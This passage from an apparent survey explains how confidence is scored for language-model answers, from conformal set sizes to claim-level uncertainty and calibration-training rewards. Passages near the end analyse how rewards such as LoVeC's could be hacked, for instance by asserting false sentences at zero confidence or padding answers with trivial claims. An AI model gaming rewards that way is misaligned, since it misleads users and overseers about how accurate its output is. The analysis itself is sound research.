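Large sets score well on coverage alone, so we also need to penalize size. Vovk and colleagues compare ten measures of size, which they call criteria of efficiency. They assume a fixed list of possible answers and unlimited data, then ask whether ranking the candidates by their true probabilities gives the best result.

It does for four of the ten measures. Two of these are the average number of candidates in a set and the average number of wrong candidates. They always agree at a given coverage, because the wrong candidates are all those in the set except the correct one, when it is present. The other two average the same quantities over all possible coverage targets.

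The other six can favour a different ranking. One of them is the share of sets with more than one candidate, which seems reasonable because a single answer is the most convenient result. Suppose three candidates have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 80%. The first two rows below follow Vovk and colleagues' example, and the third adds the program that ignores the question:

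| Rule | Sets | Coverage | Average size | Sets with more than one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by true probability | Always the top two | 80% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Treat the two weaker candidates alike | All three 60% of the time, otherwise only the top one | 80% | 2.2 | 60% |
| Ignore the question | All three 80% of the time, otherwise none | 80% | 2.4 | 80% |

Ranking the three rules by average set size gives the right order. Ranking them by the share of sets with more than one candidate favors the second rule, which ignores the difference between 0.3 and 0.2, and places the uninformed program above the first rule. Vovk and colleagues compare such criteria to improper scoring rules, but avoid the word "improper" because some of the criteria may still prove useful.

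Each candidate added to a set increases its size by one and the expected coverage by the candidate's probability. To reach a target coverage with the smallest average set size, we therefore include the likeliest candidates first, across all questions. This can leave hard questions with empty sets. Suppose nine questions in ten have one certain answer, and the tenth has ten equally likely candidates. The smallest sets with 90% coverage contain one answer for each easy question and none for the hard one. Reporting coverage separately for different kinds of questions, as Rubashevskii and colleagues do, would reveal this.

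Like AUROC, even a good efficiency criterion depends only on the order of the probabilities. Squaring every probability changes the cut-off but leaves the sets the same, so a model with badly calibrated confidence can still have ideal coverage and set size. With free-form answers, different wordings of the same answer also increase the set size, and a single vague answer can keep the size at one if the matcher accepts it.

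Coverage and size can be combined by giving a set one point for containing the right answer and charging a fixed price c for each candidate. When only one candidate can be right, the expected score is

Σ (p_i − c),

where the sum covers the candidates in the set. It is highest when the set contains exactly those with a probability above c. With c = 0.25, {Canberra, Sydney} has an expected score of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. Adding Melbourne lowers it to 0.25, and listing all three cities 90% of the time and nothing otherwise gives 0.225. Like the abstention scores with a single threshold, this score is proper but not strictly proper.

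The abstention score that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one can be applied to each claim left in a filtered text. Keeping a claim then raises the expected score only if its probability of being true is above t. An empty text scores zero, and each false claim lowers the total by t.

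## How is confidence assigned to the claims in a long answer?

Filtering a long answer requires a confidence for each claim, because a reader given only a single confidence for the whole text would not know which claims to doubt. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) includes a biography of the actor Andrew Shue written by Llama-3-8B. The model wrote that Shue is an actor, producer and former professional soccer player, gave a date and place of birth, and listed several roles. It wrongly included Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*, a part played by Emilio Estevez.

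### From a text to a list of claims

A language model first splits the text into claims. Bakman and colleagues run this step twice, because the first pass often leaves several claims in one sentence. The Shue biography became 25 claims, but one still combines an injury, a retirement and a year. The list contains both "is a producer" and "has worked as a producer", so that fact counts twice. It also leaves out the statement that one of Shue's characters was the main characters' older brother.

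Each claim must make sense on its own, so "He was born on January 20, 1967" becomes "Andrew Shue was born on January 20, 1967". In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the original text, 13 needed surrounding context to make sense, and the model missed only three claims.

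After a method assigns a confidence to each claim, a checker decides whether the claim is true, which introduces more errors. The FActScore procedure gives a language model text from Wikipedia and asks whether the text supports the claim, so a true claim that the article does not mention counts as wrong. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) compared a ChatGPT version of this checker with human labels on 100 claims, and it was right on 77.2%. It accepted "Van Gogh was a pastor", which people rejected, and rejected a true claim about Latin music in Ray Charles's work. More recent models may do better. Bouchard and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed on 89% to 92% of claims, though the two models could share some mistakes.

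### Token probabilities

The method that takes the least computation uses the probability of the tokens that express the claim as the confidence score. The rewritten claim may use different words from the original text, so a language model has to match the two. Fadeeva and colleagues discarded about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13B because this matching failed.

Plain token probabilities also mix three kinds of uncertainty: which fact to mention next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only the last matters for correctness. Fadeeva and colleagues isolate it with claim-conditioned probability. Suppose the model has written "Shue's wife is a" and is choosing the next word, with these invented probabilities:

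| Next word | Probability | Compared with "journalist" |
|---|---|---|
| journalist | 0.40 | The word the model wrote |
| reporter | 0.20 | Same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | A conflicting answer |
| native (as in "native of Michigan") | 0.30 | A different kind of fact |

The plain probability of "journalist" is 0.40. Claim-conditioned probability adds up the words with the same meaning and ignores those that would begin a different kind of fact:

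(0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.86.

An entailment model sorts up to ten alternatives for each word. A claim's confidence is the product of the values of its words, and words such as "the" get a value of 1.

On biographies of 100 famous people, this method had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, depending on the model, 0.04 to 0.07 higher than plain token probability. It added only 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting claim extraction. On the 100 claims with human labels, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the checker that could consult Wikipedia, though this is a small sample.

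*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a claim can be false even when each of its tokens is likely given the previous ones. For example, the Shue biography wrongly connects Shue with *The Breakfast Club*. Once the biography mentions the film, "Andrew Clark" is a plausible continuation because the film has a character of that name.

### Support in other samples

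Another approach is to ask for the biography several more times and count how many of the new versions support each claim:

support(c) = (number of samples that support c) / (number of samples).

If two of five new biographies also say that Shue played Andrew Clark, the claim gets a confidence of 0.4. This method does not require token probabilities, and the same five biographies can be used to score every claim.

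Some samples may neither support nor contradict a claim, so its confidence score depends on how the method counts those samples. Suppose that, for one such sample, an entailment model assigns a probability of 0.1 to support, 0.1 to contradiction and 0.8 to neither. Counting only support gives 0.1, counting everything except contradiction gives 0.9, and ignoring the neutral part gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. Bouchard and colleagues tested all three on claims from five models and two datasets, and counting only support had the highest AUROC in all ten combinations. A possible reason is that models tend to repeat the facts they have learned best, so a claim missing from many samples would be more likely to be wrong. However, counting only support gives low confidence to a true but minor fact if most samples leave it out.

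A more elaborate version extracts claims from every sample, merges the duplicates and links each claim to the samples that support it. Claims nearer the centre of the resulting network get higher confidence. One measure of how central a claim is, closeness centrality, is high when the claim has short paths to all the other claims and samples.

### New questions and stated confidence

Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to biographies by turning each claim into questions that the claim could answer, asking the model those questions, and computing semantic entropy over the replies. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work well, because the model may describe the person's family in one sample and profession in the next. They tested the method on 150 hand-labelled claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people.

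Writing a good question is difficult when the claim is very short. "What is Andrew Shue's profession?" has several correct answers, so different replies do not mean that "Andrew Shue is a producer" is wrong, but "Is Andrew Shue a producer?" reveals the answer. Bouchard and colleagues describe the same problem with the comedian and actor Katherine Ryan. A sentence that lists all her professions works better, because the full list is the only correct answer to a question about them.

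A scoring method also needs to compare the replies with the original claim. If the model answers "Emilio Estevez" whenever it is asked who played Andrew Clark, the replies agree with each other but contradict the biography. The question-based scores that Bouchard and colleagues define compare the replies only with each other, so they would give the false claim about Shue full confidence. Bakman and colleagues avoid this by assigning the highest possible uncertainty when a reply does not match the claim.

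Finally, the model can output a confidence for each claim. Bouchard and colleagues prompt it with the original question and one claim to choose from six phrases between "No chance (0%)" and "Almost certain (100%)". *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains a model to write each claim together with a calibrated confidence.

### Which methods worked best?

Bakman and colleagues adapted 19 methods, most of them designed for short answers, and tested them on claims from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions about broader topics from a dataset called LongFact, which produced between 1,049 and 1,780 claims per model and dataset. They compared three ways of applying each method:

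- **Original question:** treat the claim as an answer to the original request.
- **New question:** treat the claim as an answer to a question written for it.
- **New question and answer:** have the model answer that question again, and score the new answer if it matches the claim.

The third approach generally worked best and the first worst. When applied to the original question, a measure such as semantic entropy gives every claim in a biography the same value. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always worked better than using one, but it takes a lot of computation. A method that samples five answers per question needs at least 625 answers for a biography with 25 claims. Even then, the methods were worse at separating right from wrong than they were on short questions such as those in TriviaQA. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact values.

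Bouchard and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 500 biographies, 400 science and geography questions and ten extra samples per answer. All four authors worked at CVS Health, a US healthcare company, and received stock from it, which they declare as a conflict of interest. They also distribute the tested methods as free software. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Meta. The table averages the AUROC over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model, and gives the number of extra model calls for an answer with 25 claims:

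| Source of confidence | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in other samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Network of claims and samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 31 |
| New questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 176 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 26 |

Simple support scored within 0.01 of the best method for every model and dataset. Using more than five samples barely improved it, so six extra calls are usually enough, five for the samples and one to extract the claims. The network and question methods had five versions each, so choosing the best version after seeing the results slightly favours them. Even so, the network method gained almost nothing from its extra calls.

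Scoring whole sentences took less work but was less accurate, with an AUROC of at most 0.72. A sentence contained about five claims on average, and one false claim can make the whole sentence wrong. Questions, however, worked better on sentences than on single claims, as the Katherine Ryan example suggests.

None of these scores is a reliable probability. The ECE of simple support was between 0.10 and 0.17. PageRank, one of the network measures, had an AUROC of 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 0.71. Its values sum to one across the network, so each claim gets a value close to zero even though most claims are true.

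The two studies rank different sets of methods, because Bakman and colleagues did not test support in other samples. In both, biographies were easier than broader topics, and methods designed for short answers did not work well on claims. Bakman and colleagues found that new questions worked better than reusing the original request, which does not conflict with the low scores for questions in the larger study.

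Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, tested several of these signals together, using five samples per topic. The table shows the average AUROC over six models, or five for claim-conditioned probability, which was unavailable for GPT-4o:

| Source of confidence | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Token entropy of answers to new questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
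| Support in other samples | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Support combined with new questions (IUQ) | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The paper's own method, IUQ, checks whether the new answers contradict the claim or earlier answers, and carries part of any doubt over to later claims. It used about 47% more tokens than the network method. The printed formula multiplies support by the amount of contradiction, so a claim with no support would get an uncertainty of zero. The experiments therefore probably used a different calculation. The results suggest that questions are more useful alongside sample support than in place of it.

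### One number for the whole answer

Some uses, such as deciding whether to show an answer at all, require a single confidence. Suppose a biography has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3:

| Combination | Formula | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | 0.77 | The share of claims that are true |
| Product | Π pᵢ | 0.18 | The chance that all claims are true |
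| Minimum | min pᵢ | 0.30 | The highest possible chance that all are true |
| Geometric mean | (Π pᵢ)^(1/n) | 0.71 | No specific event |
| Average of claims above 0.5 | (1/k) Σ pᵢ over the k claims kept | 0.89 | The share of true claims after deleting the rest |

All of these interpretations assume that the individual confidences are calibrated. The average needs no further assumption, but it gives every claim equal weight, including duplicates and trivial facts. The product also assumes that the claims are independent. In the Shue biography, three of the claims are that Shue starred in the film *Mallrats*, that Jason Lee co-starred, and that Jeremy London did too. If each has a 0.8 chance of being true, and the second and third are true whenever the first is, the chance that all three are true is 0.8, but the product is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

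The lowest confidence among the claims is an upper limit on the probability that all of them are true, regardless of how the claims depend on one another. The geometric mean of the claims' confidences corrects for the number of claims, just as the geometric mean of token probabilities corrects for the number of tokens in a string.

Bouchard and colleagues compared four ways to combine the confidence scores of an answer's claims into one score: the average, the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average. They measured how strongly each correlated with the share of the answer's claims that were correct. The plain average did best overall, while using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This test favours the average because the share of correct claims is itself an average. The minimum may be more useful for a medical answer in which one false claim could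 cause harm.

The best method for scoring individual claims was not always the best for scoring whole answers. On science and geography questions, averaged support had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.50 with the share of correct claims, depending on the model. A question-based score that checked whether the replies contradicted one another had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.61, even though it was worse at identifying individual errors.

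Deleting doubtful claims changes both the answer and its score. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less confident half of the claims from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Unlike conformal filtering, this does not guarantee any level of accuracy. It also hides the low-confidence claims from the reader, so the researchers' software reports the original answer and every claim's confidence alongside the shortened version.

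## Why do scores that work on short answers fail on long ones?

Suppose a model writes an answer with thirty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all thirty are right is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, so a calibrated confidence in the whole answer would be about 21%. But the answer contains only 1.5 errors on average, and many readers would find it useful. A reader can learn little from the 21% about how much of the text to trust.

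Scoring a whole answer as correct or incorrect becomes less informative as answers get longer. If an answer contains 100 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, only 0.6% of such answers are entirely correct. A model that states zero confidence in every answer then has a Brier score of 0.006 and almost perfect calibration, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

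Semantic entropy fails for a related reason. Two long answers have the same meaning only if they agree on every claim. Suppose each of the thirty claims in one sample has an 80% chance of also appearing in another. The two samples match with probability 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so for at least 94% of questions, each sample forms its own cluster. Count-based semantic entropy is then at its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, whether or not the model knows the subject. With nearly all values tied, the AUROC is close to 0.5.

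### Claims that fail together

Scoring each claim separately avoids both problems, but claims in the same answer are rarely independent. Suppose a model writing a biography confuses the person with a namesake 5% of the time, which makes all thirty claims wrong, and otherwise gets all thirty right. Each claim has a 95% chance of being right, and so does the whole answer. If the claims were independent, the chance that all thirty were right would be only 21%.

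Applying a Brier penalty to each claim gives the same expected total in both cases. Expected values add up even when outcomes depend on one another, so stating 95% for every claim is optimal in both, with an expected total penalty of 30 × 0.0475 ≈ 1.4. The score is still proper, but it doesn't reward identifying which claims are right or wrong together.

Dependence also means that a test contains less evidence than its number of claims suggests. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two claims in the same answer, n claims measure average accuracy only as precisely as

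n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the mistaken-identity example ρ is 1, so thirty claims are worth a single test. With ρ = 0.2, they are worth 4.4. A study of 100 biographies with 3,000 claims would then have a standard error of 1.0 percentage point around an accuracy of 95%, not the 0.4 points that a calculation for independent claims gives.

### Errors that spread along the answer

Studying how errors spread requires reliable labels for every part of a text, which fact-checking models can't guarantee. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, therefore built a benchmark called SALT from tasks whose complete answer a program can compute in advance. Each answer divides naturally into small units:

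| Task | What the model has to write | Units in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of every letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | A large matrix made by multiplying entries of two smaller ones | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that the given formulas determine | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a text, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |
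| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | Every entry of the product | 863 |

A unit is right only if it exactly matches the reference unit in the same position. The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and weighted tasks equally in the averages. The models often failed to sustain even the simple DNA rule, with an average accuracy of 37.8%.

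Calibration got steadily worse as the answer went on. With the mean token probability of each unit as its confidence, the ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, and calibration probably worsened because token probabilities did not fall with it, since a model can continue fluently from a mistake.

The strict matching by position may account for part of the increase. If a model skips one DNA letter and copies the rest perfectly, every later letter is shifted by one place and most count as wrong. Using a more flexible alignment affected the results on some of the tasks.

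The pattern changed when the researchers recalibrated the confidence scores by sorting them into bins and replacing each score with its bin's accuracy on separate labelled answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was then high at the start of the answer but dropped quickly and stayed low. Using the same correction throughout the answer would have this effect if early units are more accurate than later ones with the same raw score. Binning also made the scores worse at ranking right units above wrong ones.

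To test whether mistakes cause further mistakes, Amit and colleagues edited partly written DNA answers. They replaced right letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with right ones, and had the model write the next letter again. On average, corrupting earlier letters made the next one 23 percentage points less likely to be right, and correcting them made it 12 points more likely. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

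Length was separately associated with errors. For answers with no earlier mistakes, the fitted chance that the next letter was right fell from 0.92 at the start to about 0.23 at the longest lengths, with most of the drop in the first 70 letters. This drop is large, although the researchers call the effect of length "bounded". They did not vary length experimentally, so this part of the result is weaker evidence that length causes errors.

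### Good ranking across answers, poor ranking within them

To decide which sentence of an answer to check, a reader needs confidence scores that differ within that answer. An AUROC that pools claims from many answers can be high even when the scores don't. Suppose a model answers an easy question with nine right claims and one wrong one, all at a confidence of 0.9, and a hard question with one right claim and nine wrong ones, all at 0.1. The AUROC over all twenty claims is 0.90, but within each answer it is 0.50, because every claim in the answer has the same confidence.

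In SALT, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual units within single answers, so their token probabilities were often little better than chance at locating an error. In the pooled comparison, confidence ranked whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, more accurately than single units. This helps a user decide which row to recompute, but not which entry in it is wrong.

Amit and colleagues compared otherwise similar models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning made scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On average, accuracy rose by 78% in relative terms, while AUROC, which measures this ranking, fell by 23%. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved by 61%, but higher accuracy statistically explained that improvement.

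### When a long answer has a short conclusion

Some long answers end in a result that can be checked on its own. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four kinds of confidence on such questions in science and mathematics. They collected 685,000 responses from twelve openly available models on seven datasets, from school science to graduate-level problems. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA.

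For arithmetic, a follow-up prompt extracted the final number. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option in a separate response, and a follow-up prompt determined whether it had accepted that option. All four methods scored the same stored responses:

| Method | What happened on long responses |
|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability, multiplied over the whole text | Close to zero for nearly every response |
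| P(True) | Close to one for many models, right or wrong |
| Stated confidence | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| Agreement on the final answer across ten samples | Rose with accuracy and was well calibrated |

The first failure is the length effect described earlier for whole strings. Even when every token scores 0.999, multiplying the scores gives a 2,403-token response a confidence of only 0.09. A single word that the entailment model misjudges can also lower the whole product.

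P(True) had a different problem, which came from the token probabilities it uses. Instruction tuning had pushed many models to put almost all their probability on one option, so the scores hardly varied between easy and hard questions. Recalibration can lower such scores but can't restore the lost differences. Stated confidence was slightly more informative for some reasoning models, especially the gpt-oss family on hard questions.

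Agreement does not depend on how confident any one response looks. Müller and colleagues think this may explain why agreement works well, but they did not test it directly.

The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. In the tests described earlier, agreement among commercial models greatly overstated accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. In the multiple-choice part of this benchmark, the model only had to accept or reject an option, which is easier than naming an answer unaided. Rejecting every option would be right 75% of the time. One of the paper's summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, would be perfect even if every confidence score were 30 points too high.

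More importantly, the method reduces a long answer to its final answer, so it gives no confidence for the steps before it and can't score a biography, which has no final answer to compare. The researchers left out semantic entropy because extracting claims from these responses often yielded tens or hundreds of trivial ones, and each would need more model calls.

### A proper score does not choose the claims

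Even perfect labels would leave a problem of incentives. With one question and one answer, the correctness-plus-Brier reward has an expected value of p² for honest confidence, so the model should give its most likely answer. In a long answer, the model also decides which claims to make and how many. The proof does not cover that choice, and the result depends on how the evaluator combines the claims:

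| Answer, with honest confidence | Average Brier penalty | Sum of p² | Average of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten substantial claims at 60% | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| The same ten plus twenty trivial claims at 99% | 0.087 | 23.2 | 0.77 |
| One trivial claim at 99% | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Adding twenty trivial claims cuts the average Brier penalty by almost two-thirds, even though the model is no more certain about the claims that matter. Summing p² rewards padding because every claim with any chance of being right raises the total. Stating a 90% claim in three ways raises its contribution from 0.81 to 2.43. Averaging p² instead favours an answer that contains only the safest claim.

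One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty c for each claim. The expected gain becomes p² − c, so a claim raises the expected score only if p is above √c. With a penalty of 0.36, the 60% claims gain nothing on average, but each trivial claim still gains 0.62. The penalty discourages guessing, but to discourage platitudes, someone has to judge how much each claim is worth to the reader.

These scores don't account for omissions. If a medical summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, it contains no claim about the allergy to mark wrong. Scoring an omission requires a list of what the answer should have contained, or a question that the missing fact would have answered.

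### Scoring what a reader can predict

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) scores a long text by the forecasts readers make after reading it. A reader sees the text, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The text's score is the log score of that forecast, ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability the reader gave to the true answer. A model is linguistically calibrated if readers who rely on its texts make calibrated forecasts.

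For example, if a text leads a reader to give the band Alt-J a probability of 0.90 and Blur 0.05, it scores −0.11 if the correct answer is Alt-J and −3.00 if it is Blur. Trivial claims add nothing to the score because they don't help the reader answer the question. A text that omits the relevant fact scores badly because the reader has to guess.

To train Llama 2 7B, the researchers first sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning with the log score. Human readers would have been too slow, so one model extracted the possible answers from each text and another assigned them probabilities.

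Those probabilities did not automatically add up to one, and the log score depends only on the probability given to the true answer. A text that led the simulated reader to give every candidate a probability of 1 would therefore have scored perfectly. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty of λ|1 − Σf| from the score, where Σf is the sum of the probabilities and λ is above 1. Scaling honest probabilities up by a factor S raises the log score by ln S but adds a penalty of λ(S − 1), which is always larger when S is above 1.

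On TriviaQA, human and simulated readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as those made with a version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions. The researchers evaluated the forecasts with ECE instead of the log score because readers sometimes gave the true answer a probability of zero.

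Band and colleagues trained their model on a narrower task than the definition covers. They turned each trivia question into a request for a paragraph about it, so the request largely revealed what the reader would ask. The training therefore did not penalize the model for leaving out other useful facts. A stricter test would use several questions that the request does not reveal.

They also tested the model on biographies of 500 people, which it had not seen in training. It had better claim-level accuracy and ECE than the models trained for factuality. Surprisingly, part of the accuracy gain appeared even before reinforcement learning, and the researchers attribute this part to less precise claims. In an example about the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, the factuality-trained model gave a birth year and dates for moves between teams. The linguistically calibrated model gave no dates, and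 wrote that it was unsure whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland.

### A confidence after every sentence

More recent methods train models to state a number within the text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, have the model add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model rates the sentence on the same scale, and both numbers are divided by 10. For confidence c and factual rating f, the core of the reward is

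f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. The best report is the expected rating. It is not quite a probability of being right, because a sentence that is certain to be half correct should get 0.5, as should one that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on questions about people, places and other subjects from real chatbot conversations. To compare methods fairly, they also had each method rate the same fixed texts. The table shows results on those texts, with factual ratings from GPT-4o and search results. The rank correlation measures how well confidence orders the sentences by factual rating.

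| Source of confidence | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Agreement with other samples | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Training with a linear reward | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.54 |
| Training with a quadratic reward | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.55 |
| Training with the log reward | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |

The original model's low calibration error is misleading because its confidence hardly distinguished good sentences from bad ones. Training with the log reward ranked sentences about as well as sampling did, but it gave much better calibrated scores and took roughly a twentieth of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the log reward's advantage to its being a proper scoring rule. The quadratic reward is also proper, so the difference between the two rewards must come from something else, such as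 the log reward's heavier penalty for confident errors.

When the researchers hid the confidences of earlier sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Earlier scores may carry information about later sentences because errors cluster, but the unfamiliar format could also have hurt the model's performance.

Under the theory described earlier, this reward should be open to hacking. The published code rescales the log score and adds a bonus of at most 1.5 points for factual accuracy. A model gets 31.6 points for a sentence that is certainly false if it assigns the sentence a confidence of 0. An honest sentence with a 50% chance of being right gets 27.7 points on average, and the deliberately false sentence scores higher until that chance reaches about 95%. Averaging over sentences also favours short, safe answers.

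Neither problem appeared in the experiments. The average answer length fell from 134 to 131 words, and the average factual rating rose from 0.72 to 0.73. Training made a single pass over the questions and changed fewer than 1% of the model's parameters, so it may have been too limited for the model to learn to exploit the loophole. Tan and colleagues likewise found that hackable rewards lowered accuracy on some datasets but not on others.

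Other researchers have since used similar rewards. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies the log score either to each sentence or to a whole report with a graded quality rating. Its reward includes no bonus for correctness, so a worthless report with zero confidence would receive the best possible reward. The researchers track report quality separately to check that it stays stable. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) combines a target confidence for each sentence with a Brier-based term and a separate reward for a correct answer.

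### Training confidence and accuracy separately

*Think Through Uncertainty* gives a reason to keep the two objectives apart. Its model lists claims with confidences, drops those below 0.8 and writes the final text from the rest. The researchers first tried a joint reward that adds up, for each claim,

z + 1 − (z − p)² − ε,

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, p is the stated confidence and ε is a price per claim. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9.

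One explanation the researchers offer is that calibration had too little influence on the total score. With their usual deduction of 0.6 per claim, one additional true claim at 0.9 confidence adds 1.39 points, while lowering the confidence in a false claim from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only 0.32. Since the training method compares whole answers, differences in the number of true claims outweigh differences in calibration. The formula also has a flaw that the researchers do not discuss. It adds a constant 1 for each claim, which is more than the deduction, so even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 points if its confidence is 0.

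Their alternative trains the model in stages. After teaching it to write relevant, checkable claims, they show it pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and train it to prefer the better calibrated one. The last stage rewards accuracy with Σ(z − 0.6), applied only to the words of the claims so that it does not act directly on the confidences. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false answers:

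| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and relevance only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, best AUROC | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Calibration pairs added | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Calibration pairs, then accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separate training gave the best AUROC, but the joint reward gave a lower Brier score, which is the only strictly proper measure in the table. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, assigning a confidence of 0.844 to every claim would have given a Brier score of just 0.13. The final model's confidence is therefore more useful for choosing which claims to drop than for estimating how likely each claim is to be correct.

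Comparing different confidences for the same claims seems to have produced the gain. Training calibration separately was not enough on its own, since the AUROC was 0.602 when the researchers did this but still compared whole answers with different claims.

In the last stage, a true claim earns 1 point and every claim has 0.6 points deducted, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. A trivial claim that is 99% likely to be true still earns 0.39 points on average, so the researchers rely on the relevance check to prevent padding. They measured omissions on FactRBench, which lists the facts each answer should include, and found that the model covered about as many as the original Llama. When they raised the deduction to 1, the model left out more. A true claim then earns nothing and a false one loses a point, so the model has no reason to add any claim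 that might be wrong.
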